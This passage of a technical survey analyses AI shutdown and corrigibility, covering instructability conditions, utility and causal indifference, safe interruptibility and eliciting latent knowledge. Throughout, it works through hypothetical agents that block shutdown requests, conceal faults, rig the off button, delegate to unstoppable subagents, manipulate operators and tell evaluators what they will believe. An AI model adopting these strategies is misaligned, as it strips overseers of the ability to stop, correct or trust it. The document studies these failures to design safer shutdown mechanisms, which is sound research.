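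E[U] = Σ P(pa) · E[U | pa] ≥ Σ P(pa) · E[U_{S=0} | pa] = E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The last step is caution, which is needed because vigilance and obedience alone guarantee only that the policy is no worse than shutdown. In the hospital example, that guarantee is not very reassuring.

The guarantee does not ensure that an agent is useful. A machine that immediately and harmlessly switches itself off meets all three conditions. The conditions also allow an agent to cause shutdown requests, which the third of the 2015 desiderata forbids. Thorstad drops that ban too, but he requires only that the agent not try to prevent requests, and only in specified circumstances, since the right shutdown behaviour may vary from case to case. Vigilance is stronger because it requires that the request come when the human needs it. An agent that stood by while a distracted overseer missed an obvious danger could satisfy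 Thorstad's condition but not vigilance.

The three conditions cover the parts of the informal definition of corrigibility that concern help with shutdown, working safety measures and obedient subagents, because S = 0 means that everything has stopped. They cover manipulation only in part. Carey and Everitt note that an instructable agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the net result is positive. It might even manipulate the human into being vigilant. Their definition deliberately ignores the agent's intentions, so that a tester can check behaviour without seeing inside the agent or assuming that it maximises anything. As a result, the same agent can be instructable with one overseer and not with another.

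### Agents that stop unasked, and humans who change their minds

Constant supervision is often impractical, so a designer might prefer an agent that knows when to stop. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown aligned if

E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa] implies P(S = 0 | pa) = 1.

Shutdown alignment is defined like vigilance, except that it requires the shutdown itself rather than the human's request for it. Together with caution, it guarantees benefit by the same argument as before. Every shutdown instructable policy is shutdown aligned, but some shutdown aligned policies are not shutdown instructable. For example, the chatbot that manipulates the human and then does the opposite of every instruction is shutdown aligned.

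Shutdown alignment comes closer to implying shutdown instructability when the agent is unsure what the human wants. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown aligned policy is weakly shutdown instructable if it is cautious, doesn't shut down every time, controls its own shutdown, and can never rule out that shutdown is the better option when the human has either asked for it or failed to be vigilant. Such an agent can't work out the right answer alone, so it has to let the human give an accurate instruction and then follow it.

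The inverting chatbot does not respect a change of mind. Alexander Turner suggested in 2020 that we want corrigible agents because they don't obstruct us, whatever we turn out to want. Michael Dennis conjectured in reply that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve this. Carey and Everitt make the conjecture precise by describing a change of mind as two interventions, one that replaces the human's utility function and one that replaces her behavior in requesting shutdown. The agent's policy stays the same. The policy is non-obstructive for a set of such changes if, after each change, it gives her at least as much expected utility as shutdown would: E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}].

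No useful agent could pass this test for every possible change, since a human might stop paying attention altogether. The test therefore covers only changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human remains vigilant in every case where she was vigilant before. By the equivalence theorem, a policy passes the test for every such change exactly when it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant.

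One direction takes three steps.

1. The human is still vigilant after the change, by assumption.
2. The agent is still obedient. The test for obedience sets H by intervention, which overrides any new habits, and her new utility function comes after S in the diagram, so it can't affect whether the agent shuts down.
3. Vigilance and obedience make the policy at least as good as shutdown, as in the proof of benefit.

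For the other direction, take a policy that fails one of the two conditions and construct a change of mind that exposes it.

- If the policy doesn't ensure vigilance, the human sometimes has information on which continuing is worse than shutdown, and yet she doesn't ask. Leave her habits alone, but make her dislike continuing in those situations far more. Continuing was already the worse option there, so this doesn't alter who counts as vigilant when. The agent carries on as before and, if the dislike is strong enough, does worse than shutdown.
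- If the policy isn't obedient, there is some information on which a request wouldn't reliably stop the agent. Change her habits so that she does make a request then, and make her strongly dislike an agent that continues after one. An extra request never makes anyone less vigilant, and again the policy falls below shutdown.

The second construction shows why obedience has to cover requests that never occur at present. After a change of mind, they might.

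Suppose the user in the chatbot example comes to care only about whether the chatbot follows her instruction, scoring it 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. The inverting chatbot then always scores −1, while the chatbot that respects and obeys her always scores 1. A chatbot that shuts down regardless of her instruction scores 0 on average, because it matches the instruction half the time. The inverting and obedient chatbots were equally good for her original values, but only the obedient one leaves her in control.

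The theorem has two gaps. It does not cover caution, so an indispensable agent can be non-obstructive. It also excludes every change of mind that makes the human lose her vigilance, which might include some of the most important changes. Within those limits it is very strict, because the imagined dislike can be arbitrarily large, so a lapse in even one case in a million makes a policy obstructive.

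Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, set a weaker requirement. They count a system as safe if it eventually reaches a state it can't leave, such as being off. Such a system may resist for a while or influence the decision to stop it. As they acknowledge, it needn't be obedient or keep the human vigilant. This weaker requirement lets them show that safety survives small changes in the environment. If every policy within ε of the best one shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of the best one does so in fewer than N + 1. The exception is a policy that "plays dead" by moving to a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave.

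### A concealed fault

Vigilance depends on the human's information, and the agent can affect that information. The robot example shows how much room this leaves.

Suppose half of all robots are faulty. Letting a robot continue is worth −10 to the human if it is faulty and +10 if it isn't, and stopping it is worth 0. If the robot simply works, she sees every fault and requests shutdown in half of all cases, as in the original table. Her expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the robot blocks by concealing faults, requests get through in only 10% of all cases, all of them faulty. In the other 90% she sees nothing. Those cases consist of the 50% in which the robot is sound and the 40% in which it has a hidden fault, so when she sees nothing, continuing is worth

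(0.5 × 10 − 0.4 × 10) / 0.9 ≈ +1.1.

The human's expected utility from leaving the robot running is above 0, so she has no need to ask for shutdown and counts as vigilant. The robot is obedient, because a request cuts the power, and cautious, because stopping it does no harm. The concealing robot is therefore shutdown instructable. The benefit theorem also holds, since her overall expected utility is +1. But it would have been +5 without the concealment, and 44% of the robots she leaves running are faulty.

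Vigilance is a condition on how the human uses her information, and it only loosely limits how the robot may interfere with that information. With these numbers, the robot could hide every fault and the human could still be vigilant, because she would expect exactly 0 from continuing, which is no worse than shutdown. The condition rules out the original concealment only if a faulty robot harms her by more than 12.5, because a human who sees no sign of a fault should then stop the robot.

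Carey and Everitt write that a cautious agent that ensures vigilance cannot use threats, deception or withheld information to avoid shutdown. This claim is too strong, because the robot avoids shutdown in 40% of cases by withholding information. It is still true that the agent can't withhold so much that, given what she still knows, the human would do better to shut it down. Their comment that more information allows fewer requests is also incomplete, since here the robot gets fewer requests by giving her less information.

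Non-obstruction doesn't help either. If the human came to think that a faulty robot was worth −20, continuing when she sees nothing would be worth about −3.3. But she would still see nothing and, out of habit, not ask. She would no longer be vigilant, so the theorem excludes this change of mind.

The intention test from the previous section catches the robot, which blocks because blocking changes the instruction. Another fix would be to judge vigilance by what the human would have known if the robot had not interfered. That would require a baseline policy, as impact incentives do, and someone would have to decide how much a non-interfering robot tells people about itself.

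### An algorithm that needs to know what the human wants

Carey and Everitt turn their definition directly into an algorithm, constrained optimisation. Among all policies that meet the three conditions, the agent chooses the one with the highest expected reward R:

maximise E[R] subject to P(human vigilant) = 1, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

If any policy meets the conditions, the result is shutdown instructable by definition. The method was proposed in response to findings that utility indifference achieves only the weak form of instructability, that causal indifference requires assuming an indifferent agent keeps the human vigilant, and that value learning works only in restricted circumstances.

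For the robot with the hidden fault, the algorithm chooses to block, which meets all three conditions and earns the robot 8.1, compared with 5 for working. If the human lost 15 instead of 10 from a faulty robot, blocking would fail the vigilance condition and the algorithm would choose to work. The algorithm is therefore only as good as the definition it enforces, because it chooses whichever action earns the robot the most among those the definition allows.

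A more basic objection is that two of the three conditions contain U, the human's true utility. Designers who could write U down could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need to give the agent instructions. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the utility function, so an algorithm that takes the correct function as an input seems to assume the problem is already solved.

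Carey and Everitt raise this objection themselves and reply that the definition can serve as a target for methods that need less knowledge. To help the human stay vigilant, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, the agent could learn to explain its consequences, and interpretability tools, which examine a system's internal workings, could help detect lies. To make the agent cautious, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects without knowing exactly what people value. Obedience doesn't involve values, but the agent must understand what shutting down means, which is difficult if it runs an electricity network or has passed its work to other systems. Carey and Everitt expect some of these methods to fall short, because vigilance has to hold with probability one.

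Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that the causal work has limited practical use because it relies on an explicit account of human utility. He instead gives the agent five separate scores, with strictly decreasing weights, for waiting for the human's decision, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. The first four don't refer to what the human wants from the task. In a one-round game where the agent can act at once, wait for the human or switch itself off, he proves that the best policy is always to wait.

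But Nayebi also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, since an agent can wait for permission before doing something harmful, or do good without asking. To show that his own design benefits the human, he assumes that she is vigilant and that shutdown has non-negative expected utility, both stated in terms of her true utility. The objection therefore applies to his guarantee as well. This is less damaging than it sounds, because any theorem about human welfare has to refer to human welfare. Nayebi needs the true utility only to prove the benefit. His agent can be corrigible without it, whereas constrained optimisation needs it to choose a policy.

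His design doesn't clearly solve the problem of the concealed fault either. The truthfulness score penalises false messages, but the agent is allowed to send an empty one, so a robot could stay silent about its fault without lowering its score.

### Asking the agent what it knows

A human who can't see a fault could ask the robot whether it has one, but this helps only if the robot reports what it knows. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) use causal influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* to study whether training can ensure that the robot does so. A latent variable is one that the questioner can't observe, so the developers can't directly reward correct answers about it.

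They define an answer as truthful if it is correct, and as honest if it gives the value that the agent thinks most probable, given its model of the world and its observations. A referee who trusts a linesman and repeats his mistaken offside call is honest but not truthful. They prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations settle the question. Rewarding such an agent for correct answers therefore also rewards honesty, as long as somebody can tell which answers are correct.

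A robustly capable agent is one whose policy is optimal under every shift in the environment. Friedl and colleagues prove that every such agent is dishonest if the evaluator who gives the reward makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict. The agent says what the evaluator will believe, because that earns the reward. Unpredictable mistakes don't necessarily have this effect.

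Their main theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Suppose a system is trained to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer checks its answers. The engineer is always right during training, so "say what is true" and "say what the engineer will believe" produce the same answers and earn the same reward. The two policies give different answers only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. A training method that does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training may produce an agent that follows either policy, so it cannot guarantee honesty.

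A robot trained to report faults that inspectors can find would raise the same doubt. We could not tell from its perfect record what it will say about a fault they would miss. The theorem implies that feedback on behaviour alone leaves open whether the robot will lie about such a fault. It does not imply that the robot will lie, or that it probably will.

Much depends on the assumption that training is indifferent between agents that score equally well. Real training methods may favour some of these agents over others, and Friedl and colleagues suggest that future methods might use interpretability to give feedback on more than behaviour. They also assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address how to ask about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

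The results on capable agents and on predictable mistakes also require that the agent's answer affect nothing that in turn affects its utility. This condition fails in a shutdown problem, because a robot that admits to a fault will probably be asked to shut down, and a robot that shuts down gets 0 utility. The robot therefore has a reason to hide the fault that is unrelated to pleasing an evaluator and would remain even if training had taught it exactly which answers were true.

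## Paying the agent so that shutdown costs it nothing

The robot blocks because it loses the reward for its task when it is asked to shut down. A designer could make up the loss by giving the robot a bonus for shutting down when asked. With a fixed bonus of c, working is worth 5 + 0.5c, blocking is worth 8.1 + 0.1c, and provoking is worth 0.9 + 0.9c.

### A fixed bonus

The agent prefers working to blocking only if c is above 7.75, and prefers working to provoking only if c is below 10.25. Soares and colleagues proved that limits like these exist in general. Their first theorem is that if the bonus is too small, the agent prefers an action that makes a request less likely to its default action, even at some setback to the task. Their second theorem is that if the bonus is too large, the agent will accept a similar setback to make a request more likely.

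Their proof of the first theorem gives the lower limit as

v − pχ/δ,

where v is what the meddling action earns if no request comes, χ is what meddling costs, p is the chance of no request under the default action, and δ is how much meddling raises that chance. For the robot this is 9 − (0.5 × 1)/0.4 = 7.75. For provoking, the same correction of 1.25 is added instead of subtracted, which gives 10.25.

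| Payment for shutting down | Work | Block | Provoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Fixed, 7 | 8.5 | 8.8 | 7.2 |
| Fixed, 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Fixed, 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| Utility indifference | 10 | 9 | 9 |

The safe range shrinks as the penalty for meddling falls. If the penalty for blocking or provoking a request is 0.1 instead of 1, c has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. Only 10, the most the robot can earn when no request comes, stays inside the range however small the penalty. Soares and colleagues set the bonus this way for their simplest model. Even with this bonus, provoking earns almost as much as working, because the robot incurs the penalty only in the 10% of cases when it continues. If it could make a request certain, provoking would earn the same as working.

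A designer also has to know what the task is worth, and that can change while the agent is running. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that wins the lottery and so has more to lose from shutdown. Suppose the bonus is 10 and the robot discovers that its task is worth 20, or 19 if it meddles. Working is worth 15 and blocking shutdown is worth 18.1, so the robot blocks shutdown. If the task is worth only 5, or 4 with meddling, working is worth 7.5 and provoking shutdown is worth 9.4, so the robot provokes it.

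### Compensation that depends on the action

Armstrong's 2010 proposal avoids this by calculating the payment from the agent's own expectations. It groups together all possible worlds that share the same history up to the point where an event X either happens or doesn't. Within each group, it adjusts the utility of every world where X happens by subtracting the average utility of those worlds and adding the average utility of the worlds where X doesn't happen. The two averages are then equal for every history, so an agent that maximises the adjusted utility has no reason to care how probable X is.

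Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, adapted the idea to agents whose utility functions change, and Soares and colleagues applied a variation of it to the shutdown button. This is utility indifference. If no request comes, the agent gets the task utility U_N. If a request comes, it gets the shutdown utility U_S plus a payment

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no request; a₁] − E[U_S | request; a₁].

The first term compensates the agent for the task reward it would have expected without a request. The second subtracts what it expects to gain from shutting down, so it has no reason to seek a request either. The payment depends on the first action but not the second, so the agent can't change it once a request has come. The agent therefore picks its second action by U_S alone and shuts down.

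Substituting f into the expected utility shows what happens to the first action. If no request comes, the agent expects E[U_N | no request; a₁]. If one does, the two U_S terms cancel and it expects the same amount. The chance of a request therefore drops out, and the agent chooses the first action that maximises

E[U_N | no request; a₁].

Shutting down is worth 0 to the robot, so the payment is 10 if it worked and 9 if it blocked or provoked. Working is therefore worth 10 and the other two actions are worth 9 each, so the robot works. It would still choose to work if blocking or provoking lowered its reward by only a thousandth of a point. It also has no instrumental control incentive on the instruction, since a working robot gets 10 whichever value H takes.

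*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a cruder version of this scheme, in which the reward for shutting down equals whatever the system would otherwise expect to receive from the moment it reaches the button. This removes its reason to disobey at that point, but it may still have a reason to avoid reaching the button, or to turn itself into an agent without one.

### The rigged button

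Soares and colleagues proved that a utility-indifferent agent, until it learns whether a request has come, acts exactly like a task maximiser that believes no request will come. "Believes" here means that the agent conditions on there being no request, which can cause problems because the absence of a request can be evidence about other things.

Suppose the robot's task depends on a hidden state that is equally likely to be good or bad. Continuing yields a reward of 10 if the state is good and 0 if it is bad. The robot can give up 1 unit of reward to make humans press the shutdown button exactly when the state is bad. If it doesn't interfere with the button, presses are independent of the state.

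If the humans don't press the button, a robot that left it alone still expects (10 + 0)/2 = 5. For a robot that rigged the button, no press means that the state is good, so it expects 10 − 1 = 9. The robot therefore rigs the button. If the state then turns out to be bad, the humans press the button, and the robot collects compensation of 9, as if the state had been good.

Rigging leaves the state as likely to be bad as before, and the robot loses a point. The robot is making the same kind of inference as the passer-by who saw that Mr Jones's sprinkler was off and concluded that it was raining. Both inferences are sound, but the robot uses its inference to choose an action, so it gives up a point to make "no press" a sign that the state is good.

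Soares and colleagues found this fault in their own proposal. In their example, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and it can build a small arm that presses its shutdown button on tails. Just watching the coin is worth 5 to the agent and building the arm is worth 10, so it builds the arm. They compared this behavior to evidential decision theory, which critics say recommends that people "manage the news".

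The same incentive can lead to much worse behaviour than building an arm:

- The good outcome can be as unlikely as we like. An agent could stake everything on a long shot and have itself shut down whenever it loses. *All the indifference designs* describes the general fault: the agent will make a condition much less probable if that makes the reward under the condition larger, because it doesn't count the lost probability.
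- An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to doing something destructive after any disappointment, so that the humans press it.
- If the humans tend to press after something that the agent's flawed utility function counts as very good news, the agent has a reason to change the humans.

So utility indifference meets neither the second nor the third of the 2015 desiderata, even though it passes the test on the original robot. The rigged button is an exception to Carey and Everitt's report that indifference methods have been shown to remove the control incentive on the instruction. Suppose humans would have pressed at random half the time without rigging. If the robot still rigs the button, but H takes the value it would have had without rigging, the robot is shut down half the time and gets 9. The other half of the time it continues, and gets 9 or −1 with equal chance. Its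 expected utility falls from 9 to 6.5, so it has a control incentive on the definition given earlier.

Giving the two cases fixed weights doesn't help either. An article on utility indifference from Arbital, a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes an agent that always treats the chance of a press as 25%, whatever the true chance. In the article's example, an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting the Earth. The agent takes control of the button and commits itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid hits. Because the agent still treats the chance of a press as 25%, it now calculates that the chance of a hit is also 25%.

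### Disbelief and the history that actually happened

It can be useful for an agent to behave as if some event were impossible. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) compare two gamblers. One is certain that a coin will land tails. The other knows that the coin is fair, but if it lands heads he gets the same fixed reward whatever he does. Both will bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this equivalence holds for all "unriggable" events, whose probability the agent's policy can't change. A designer could use this result to make a robot act as if a human always checked its work, by letting its reward vary only on the rare occasions when someone does.

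But an agent can still rig how an unriggable event is connected to the rest of the world. If humans would have pressed the button half the time anyway, rigging it leaves the probability of a press at one half, so the press counts as unriggable. With a fixed bonus c for shutdown, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5c + 2.5 and rigging it is worth 0.5c + 4.5, so the robot still rigs it. The designer needs an event whose probability and connection to the rest of the world are both beyond the agent's influence, which is one attraction of the quantum measurement in Armstrong's original proposal.

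Another of Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods calculates compensation from the history that actually happened. Their example is a robot that is supposed to give wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks. Half of the customers are under 18, and the robot's impression of their age is right two times out of three. It loses a point if it asks for identification. Humans check 1% of customers, and the robot also loses a point if a check finds that it made the wrong decision. At the bar, it gains a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses one for serving someone without. The robot gives wristbands to everyone, because that earns 0.99 per customer, while giving them only to people who look old enough earns about 0.50.

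To fix this, Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the robot as having one reward function, R, at the door and another, R′, at the bar. When it changes jobs, it receives a corrective reward equal to what it could still have earned under R, minus what it now expects under R′. An extra wristband raises the reward it expects at the bar and lowers the corrective reward by the same amount, so the robot goes back to judging customers by their looks at the door and later serves anyone who has a wristband. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent with this corrective reward acts optimally for R before the change and for R′ after it.

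This method also solves the rigged-button example if we use a button press as the changeover. The robot now learns from a press that the state is bad. Continuing in a bad state would have earned 0, minus the point lost by rigging, so the compensation is −1 instead of 9. Rigging has an expected value of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × (−1) = 4, compared with 5 for leaving the button alone.

The method compensates the robot for the reward it could still have earned after the request. If the request cuts the robot's power, it could have earned nothing afterwards, so it receives no compensation and again has a reason to block the request. To fix this, the designer would have to calculate what the robot would have earned under an intervention that kept the power on.

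Armstrong and O'Rourke also note that the corrective reward isn't stable. It cancels exactly, so an agent that deleted it from its own code would expect to lose nothing. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value under R′, which gives the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

### Broken buttons and unstoppable subagents

An agent that acts as if no request will come has no incentive to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such an agent writing control software for the heavy machinery on a building site. It won't make the machines halt safely on a shutdown command if doing so takes any extra time or computing power, even if U_S includes a heavy penalty for machines that keep running after a request. They prove that the agent always chooses whichever first action is better for the task, however small the advantage and however much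 damage the action does to shutdown.

The cause is the minus sign in the payment. Anything that makes shutdown go worse lowers E[U_S | request; a₁], and since f subtracts this term, the payment rises by the same amount. The agent is fully compensated for the damage it did. The Arbital article credits Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein with finding this flaw and describes a dilemma for agents that make several choices over time. If the agent takes future changes in the payment into account, it will not mind losing its shutdown function. If it doesn't, it will disapprove of its own later versions, which will use a different payment. Soares and colleagues thought this problem harder to fix than the rigged button because compensation is central to the method. (Setting the instruction by intervention, as later designs do, gives the agent a reason to keep its subagents stoppable.)

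The disbelief also distorts ordinary decisions. A utility-indifferent agent would accept a bet that wins it 1 if nobody presses the button and loses it 1,000 if somebody does. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with subagents but still leads to bad gambles.

Carey and Everitt worked out when utility indifference is nevertheless enough. They let U_S be a penalty, −k, for failing to shut down, and they assume four things:

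1. Any first choice that is best for the task, given no request, leaves the human vigilant.
2. Any such choice leaves the agent able to obey the requests that come, which includes stopping its subagents.
3. Both instructions have some chance of occurring under every policy.
4. Shutdown does no harm under any policy.

If k is large enough, the agent is then weakly shutdown instructable. The third condition is needed because the formula conditions on each instruction, which is undefined if an instruction has probability 0. The penalty has to be large because the agent may be unsure whether a request has come, and the expected penalty from even a small chance of disobeying must outweigh the value of the task.

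These conditions assume that the agent is already vigilant, cautious and able to stop, which is most of what the designer wanted. The method adds only the willingness to stop, and only for requests that occur, because a request that never comes has no weight in the agent's expected utility.

The first condition can fail without any rigging. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, an AI system benefits from manipulating its operator even when the instruction is held fixed, so it manipulates her and then obeys her. She sometimes fails to ask for shutdown when she needs it, which makes her expected utility −1/4, and she would have done better to shut the system down. The condition can also fail for the robot with a hidden fault. If writing fault reports takes time, so that the robot earns 10 with them and 10.5 without, a utility-indifferent robot skips them. The human then doesn't find out about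 the fault, even though the robot isn't trying to influence her.

### Agents that learn from being interrupted

So far the robot has known all the probabilities in advance. A learning agent has to discover them, and it learns from the interruptions too. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) describe a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The designers wanted it to prioritize the boxes outside, but the interruptions give it a reason to stay indoors.

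Orseau and Armstrong interrupt the agent without paying it, by temporarily replacing its policy with another one, such as "stop moving". From the agent's point of view, it simply took a different action. They call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, the policy it learns approaches the best one for a world in which nobody will interrupt it again.

Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Sarsa, like Q-learning, is a standard algorithm that estimates how much reward will follow each action. After an action, both add the reward just received to an estimate of what will follow:

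- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action in the next state.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent actually took next.

When an interruption forces the agent to stop, Sarsa includes the forced action in its value estimates, but Q-learning doesn't. Suppose the robot can obey or ignore requests, and each request replaces its second action with "stop". With no discount on later rewards (γ = 1), Sarsa's estimates for working, blocking and provoking approach 5, 8.1 and 0.9, so it learns to block. Q-learning's estimates approach 10, 9 and 9, the same values as under utility indifference, so it learns to work.

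Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't. They also proved that a small change repairs Sarsa: after an interruption, it should update using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one it was forced to take. Their proofs for these algorithms make several assumptions:

- There are finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
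- Rewards are bounded, and the agent's learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly.
- The agent keeps trying every action in every state, although less and less often, and otherwise takes the action it thinks best.
- Whether an interruption occurs depends only on the current state. (This simplifies the proofs, but most of the results hold without it.)

Interruptions can prevent the agent from exploring, so some presses must have no effect. The probability that a press works must rise slowly towards 1. Orseau and Armstrong allow, for example, a probability of 1 − c′/log t after t steps. With c′ = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps, which is a drawback for an emergency button. A smaller c′ lowers that figure but leaves less room for exploration. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes the method's dependence on a slow enough schedule as a limitation.

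Whether the robot rigs the button depends on the assumption about states. If the robot can see whether the state is good or bad before it continues, Q-learning averages over both and values rigging at 4, so the robot leaves the button alone. If only the humans can see the state, the robot learns what continuing is worth only from occasions when nobody stopped it. After rigging, the state is good on almost all of these occasions, so the robot's estimate approaches 9 and it rigs the button.

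The guarantee also depends on what an interruption does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, includes one where the agent can disable its own off switch. In discussing that environment, the paper notes that Q-learning is safely interruptible when an interruption overrides the agent's action rather than holding the agent in the same state. If shutdown changes what happens in the environment, the agent can learn that shutdown lowers its reward, just as it learns about any other obstacle.

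Orseau and Armstrong extended their result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although no computer could run the agent itself. For this agent, they proved only that the loss vanishes on average over time. They left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists Sarsa and policy gradient, which is a policy-search method, among the algorithms that are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be modified to be. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) studies several agents learning at once, where interrupting one also changes what the others experience.

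All these agents learn to act as if no further interruption will come, so they have no reason to prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot whose operators switch it off at 2 a.m. every night. We would want the robot to finish its work or put it down before then, and they thought getting it to do so might need a completely different solution.

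## Intervening on the instruction instead of conditioning on it

Utility indifference leaves an agent unprepared for shutdown and can reward it for rigging the button. Causal indifference is meant to cure both faults. The agent scores each plan in two imagined cases, one in which an intervention sets the instruction to "continue" and one in which an intervention sets it to "shut down". As Carey and Everitt write it, the agent chooses the policy that maximises

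E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

R_N is the reward for the task. R_S is −k if the robot or any subagent keeps running, and 0 otherwise. The sum does not include the actual probability of a request, so the agent gains nothing by changing that probability.

In the original robot example, a request cuts the power, so the penalty never applies. Working scores 10, while blocking and provoking score 9, the same as under utility indifference. The two methods differ when the robot can rig the button, at a loss of 1 point, so that humans press it exactly when a hidden state is bad. When an intervention sets the button to "not pressed", the lack of a press is not evidence of a good state, just as a neighbour who shuts off Mr Jones's water learns nothing about the rain. Rigging the button therefore scores (10 + 0)/2 − 1 = 4, and leaving it alone scores 5.

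Jessica Taylor described a physical version of this objective in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). A three-sided die rolls out of sight. With a small probability ε, it triggers a mechanism that stops the button from going down. With the same probability, it triggers another that pushes the button down. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent earns the task reward only in the first case, with weight q, and the shutdown reward only in the second, with weight 1 − q. Pushing the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent has no reason to press it or guard it.

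This becomes a variant of utility indifference when q is close to 1, but when q is one half, the agent cares about both outcomes. Taylor expected such an agent to gather resources and put off important decisions until it had seen the button's state, because only then would it know which reward to pursue.

### A subagent that nobody can stop

Suppose the robot has a fourth option, to delegate by building a subagent. The subagent does the task slightly better, for a reward of 11, but nobody can stop it.

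Under utility indifference, delegating is worth 11 and working is worth 10, so the robot delegates. The compensation cancels the penalty for failing to shut down. Under causal indifference, delegating earns 11 when the instruction is "continue" and −k when it is "shut down". The total is 11 − k, so the robot refuses to delegate once k exceeds 1.

| Choice | Utility indifference | Causal indifference |
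|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 10 |
| Block or provoke | 9 | 9 |
| Delegate | 11 | 11 − k |
| Leave the rigged-button case alone | 5 | 5 |
| Rig the button | 9 | 4 |

Under causal indifference, the penalty needed doesn't depend on how often humans ask for shutdown, because the method gives the imagined request full weight however rare real ones are. If the robot were instead an ordinary maximiser, penalised by k only when it ignored an actual request and given no other reward after a request, a request rate of one in a thousand would require a k above 999.

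Carey and Everitt prove that, for a large enough k, causal indifference gives a shutdown instructable policy if two conditions hold:

1. For every k above some level, any policy that maximises the sum keeps the human vigilant and is cautious.
2. At least one obedient policy exists.

Suppose the size of the task reward is at most η, and every disobedient policy has at least a probability p of continuing after do(H = 0). An obedient policy incurs no penalty, so it scores at least −η. A disobedient policy scores at most η − kp, which is less than −η when k exceeds 2η/p, so any optimal policy is then obedient. For the robot, with η = 11 and p = 1, any k above 22 guarantees obedience, although k = 1 was enough to stop it delegating.

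The second condition is much weaker than its counterpart for utility indifference, which required every first action that was best for the task to leave the agent able to obey. Delegating violates that requirement, but here the robot only needs to have had the option of working instead. The resulting obedience also covers requests that are never made, because the objective evaluates the agent's response to do(H = 0) whether or not a real request occurs.

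The first condition assumes that an agent with no interest in changing the instruction will also keep the human vigilant, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Causal indifference also fails in Carey and Everitt's example of a system that gains from manipulating its operator whatever she says. It fails again with the robot that saves time by skipping its fault reports, because the human doesn't learn that she should tell it to stop.

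### Choosing where to intervene

An intervention replaces the mechanism of a single variable, so anything that affects the score only through that variable no longer affects it. The designer has to decide which variable counts as "the instruction". For example, a human learns something, decides to stop the robot and presses a button, then a wire carries a signal from the button and the robot receives it.

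Suppose the wire gets in the robot's way, and cutting it would raise the task reward from 10 to 10.2. If the designer intervenes on the signal received, the imagined shutdown signal arrives whether or not the wire is intact. Cutting the wire scores 10.2, so the robot cuts it, which disables the real button. If the designer intervenes on the button instead, a cut wire leaves the robot running after the imagined press. Cutting the wire now scores 10.2 − k, so the robot leaves it alone if k is above 0.2.

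The fault reports are upstream of both variables, so intervening on either one gives the robot no reason to write them. The designer could intervene further back, on what the human knows, but her decision would then be downstream of the intervention, and the robot could gain by influencing it. Even if the intervention sets her knowledge to "no fault", she may want to stop the robot for some other reason, and the robot would benefit from talking her out of it. Moving the intervention earlier in the chain therefore reduces what the agent may neglect but increases what it may try to manipulate.

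People can also try to stop the AI in ways the designer left out. Taylor credits Eliezer with the example of humans who push the button, find that it won't go down, and try to stop the AI with bombs. The intervention holds the button up but doesn't remove their wish to stop the AI. An agent whose goal is to do its task in this imagined case has a reason to prevent their resistance, perhaps by manipulating them.

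In the robot example, this can undo the method completely. If the humans always succeed by other means, working scores 0.5 × 10 = 5 and blocking scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, the same as for the ordinary maximiser. Blocking becomes the better choice once more than about 24% of their attempts succeed. Telling people not to resist if the button fails might remove the incentive to block, but Taylor thought this brittle and unrealistic.

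Her other problem is that the robot accepts bets it is certain to lose. Suppose someone offers it a payout of 1, for a stake of 0.1, if a human pushes the button and the button stays up. With a working button this never happens, so the robot would always lose its stake. But in the imagined case where the button is held up, the human still pushes it half the time, so the bet raises the robot's score to 10 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 10.4, and the robot accepts.

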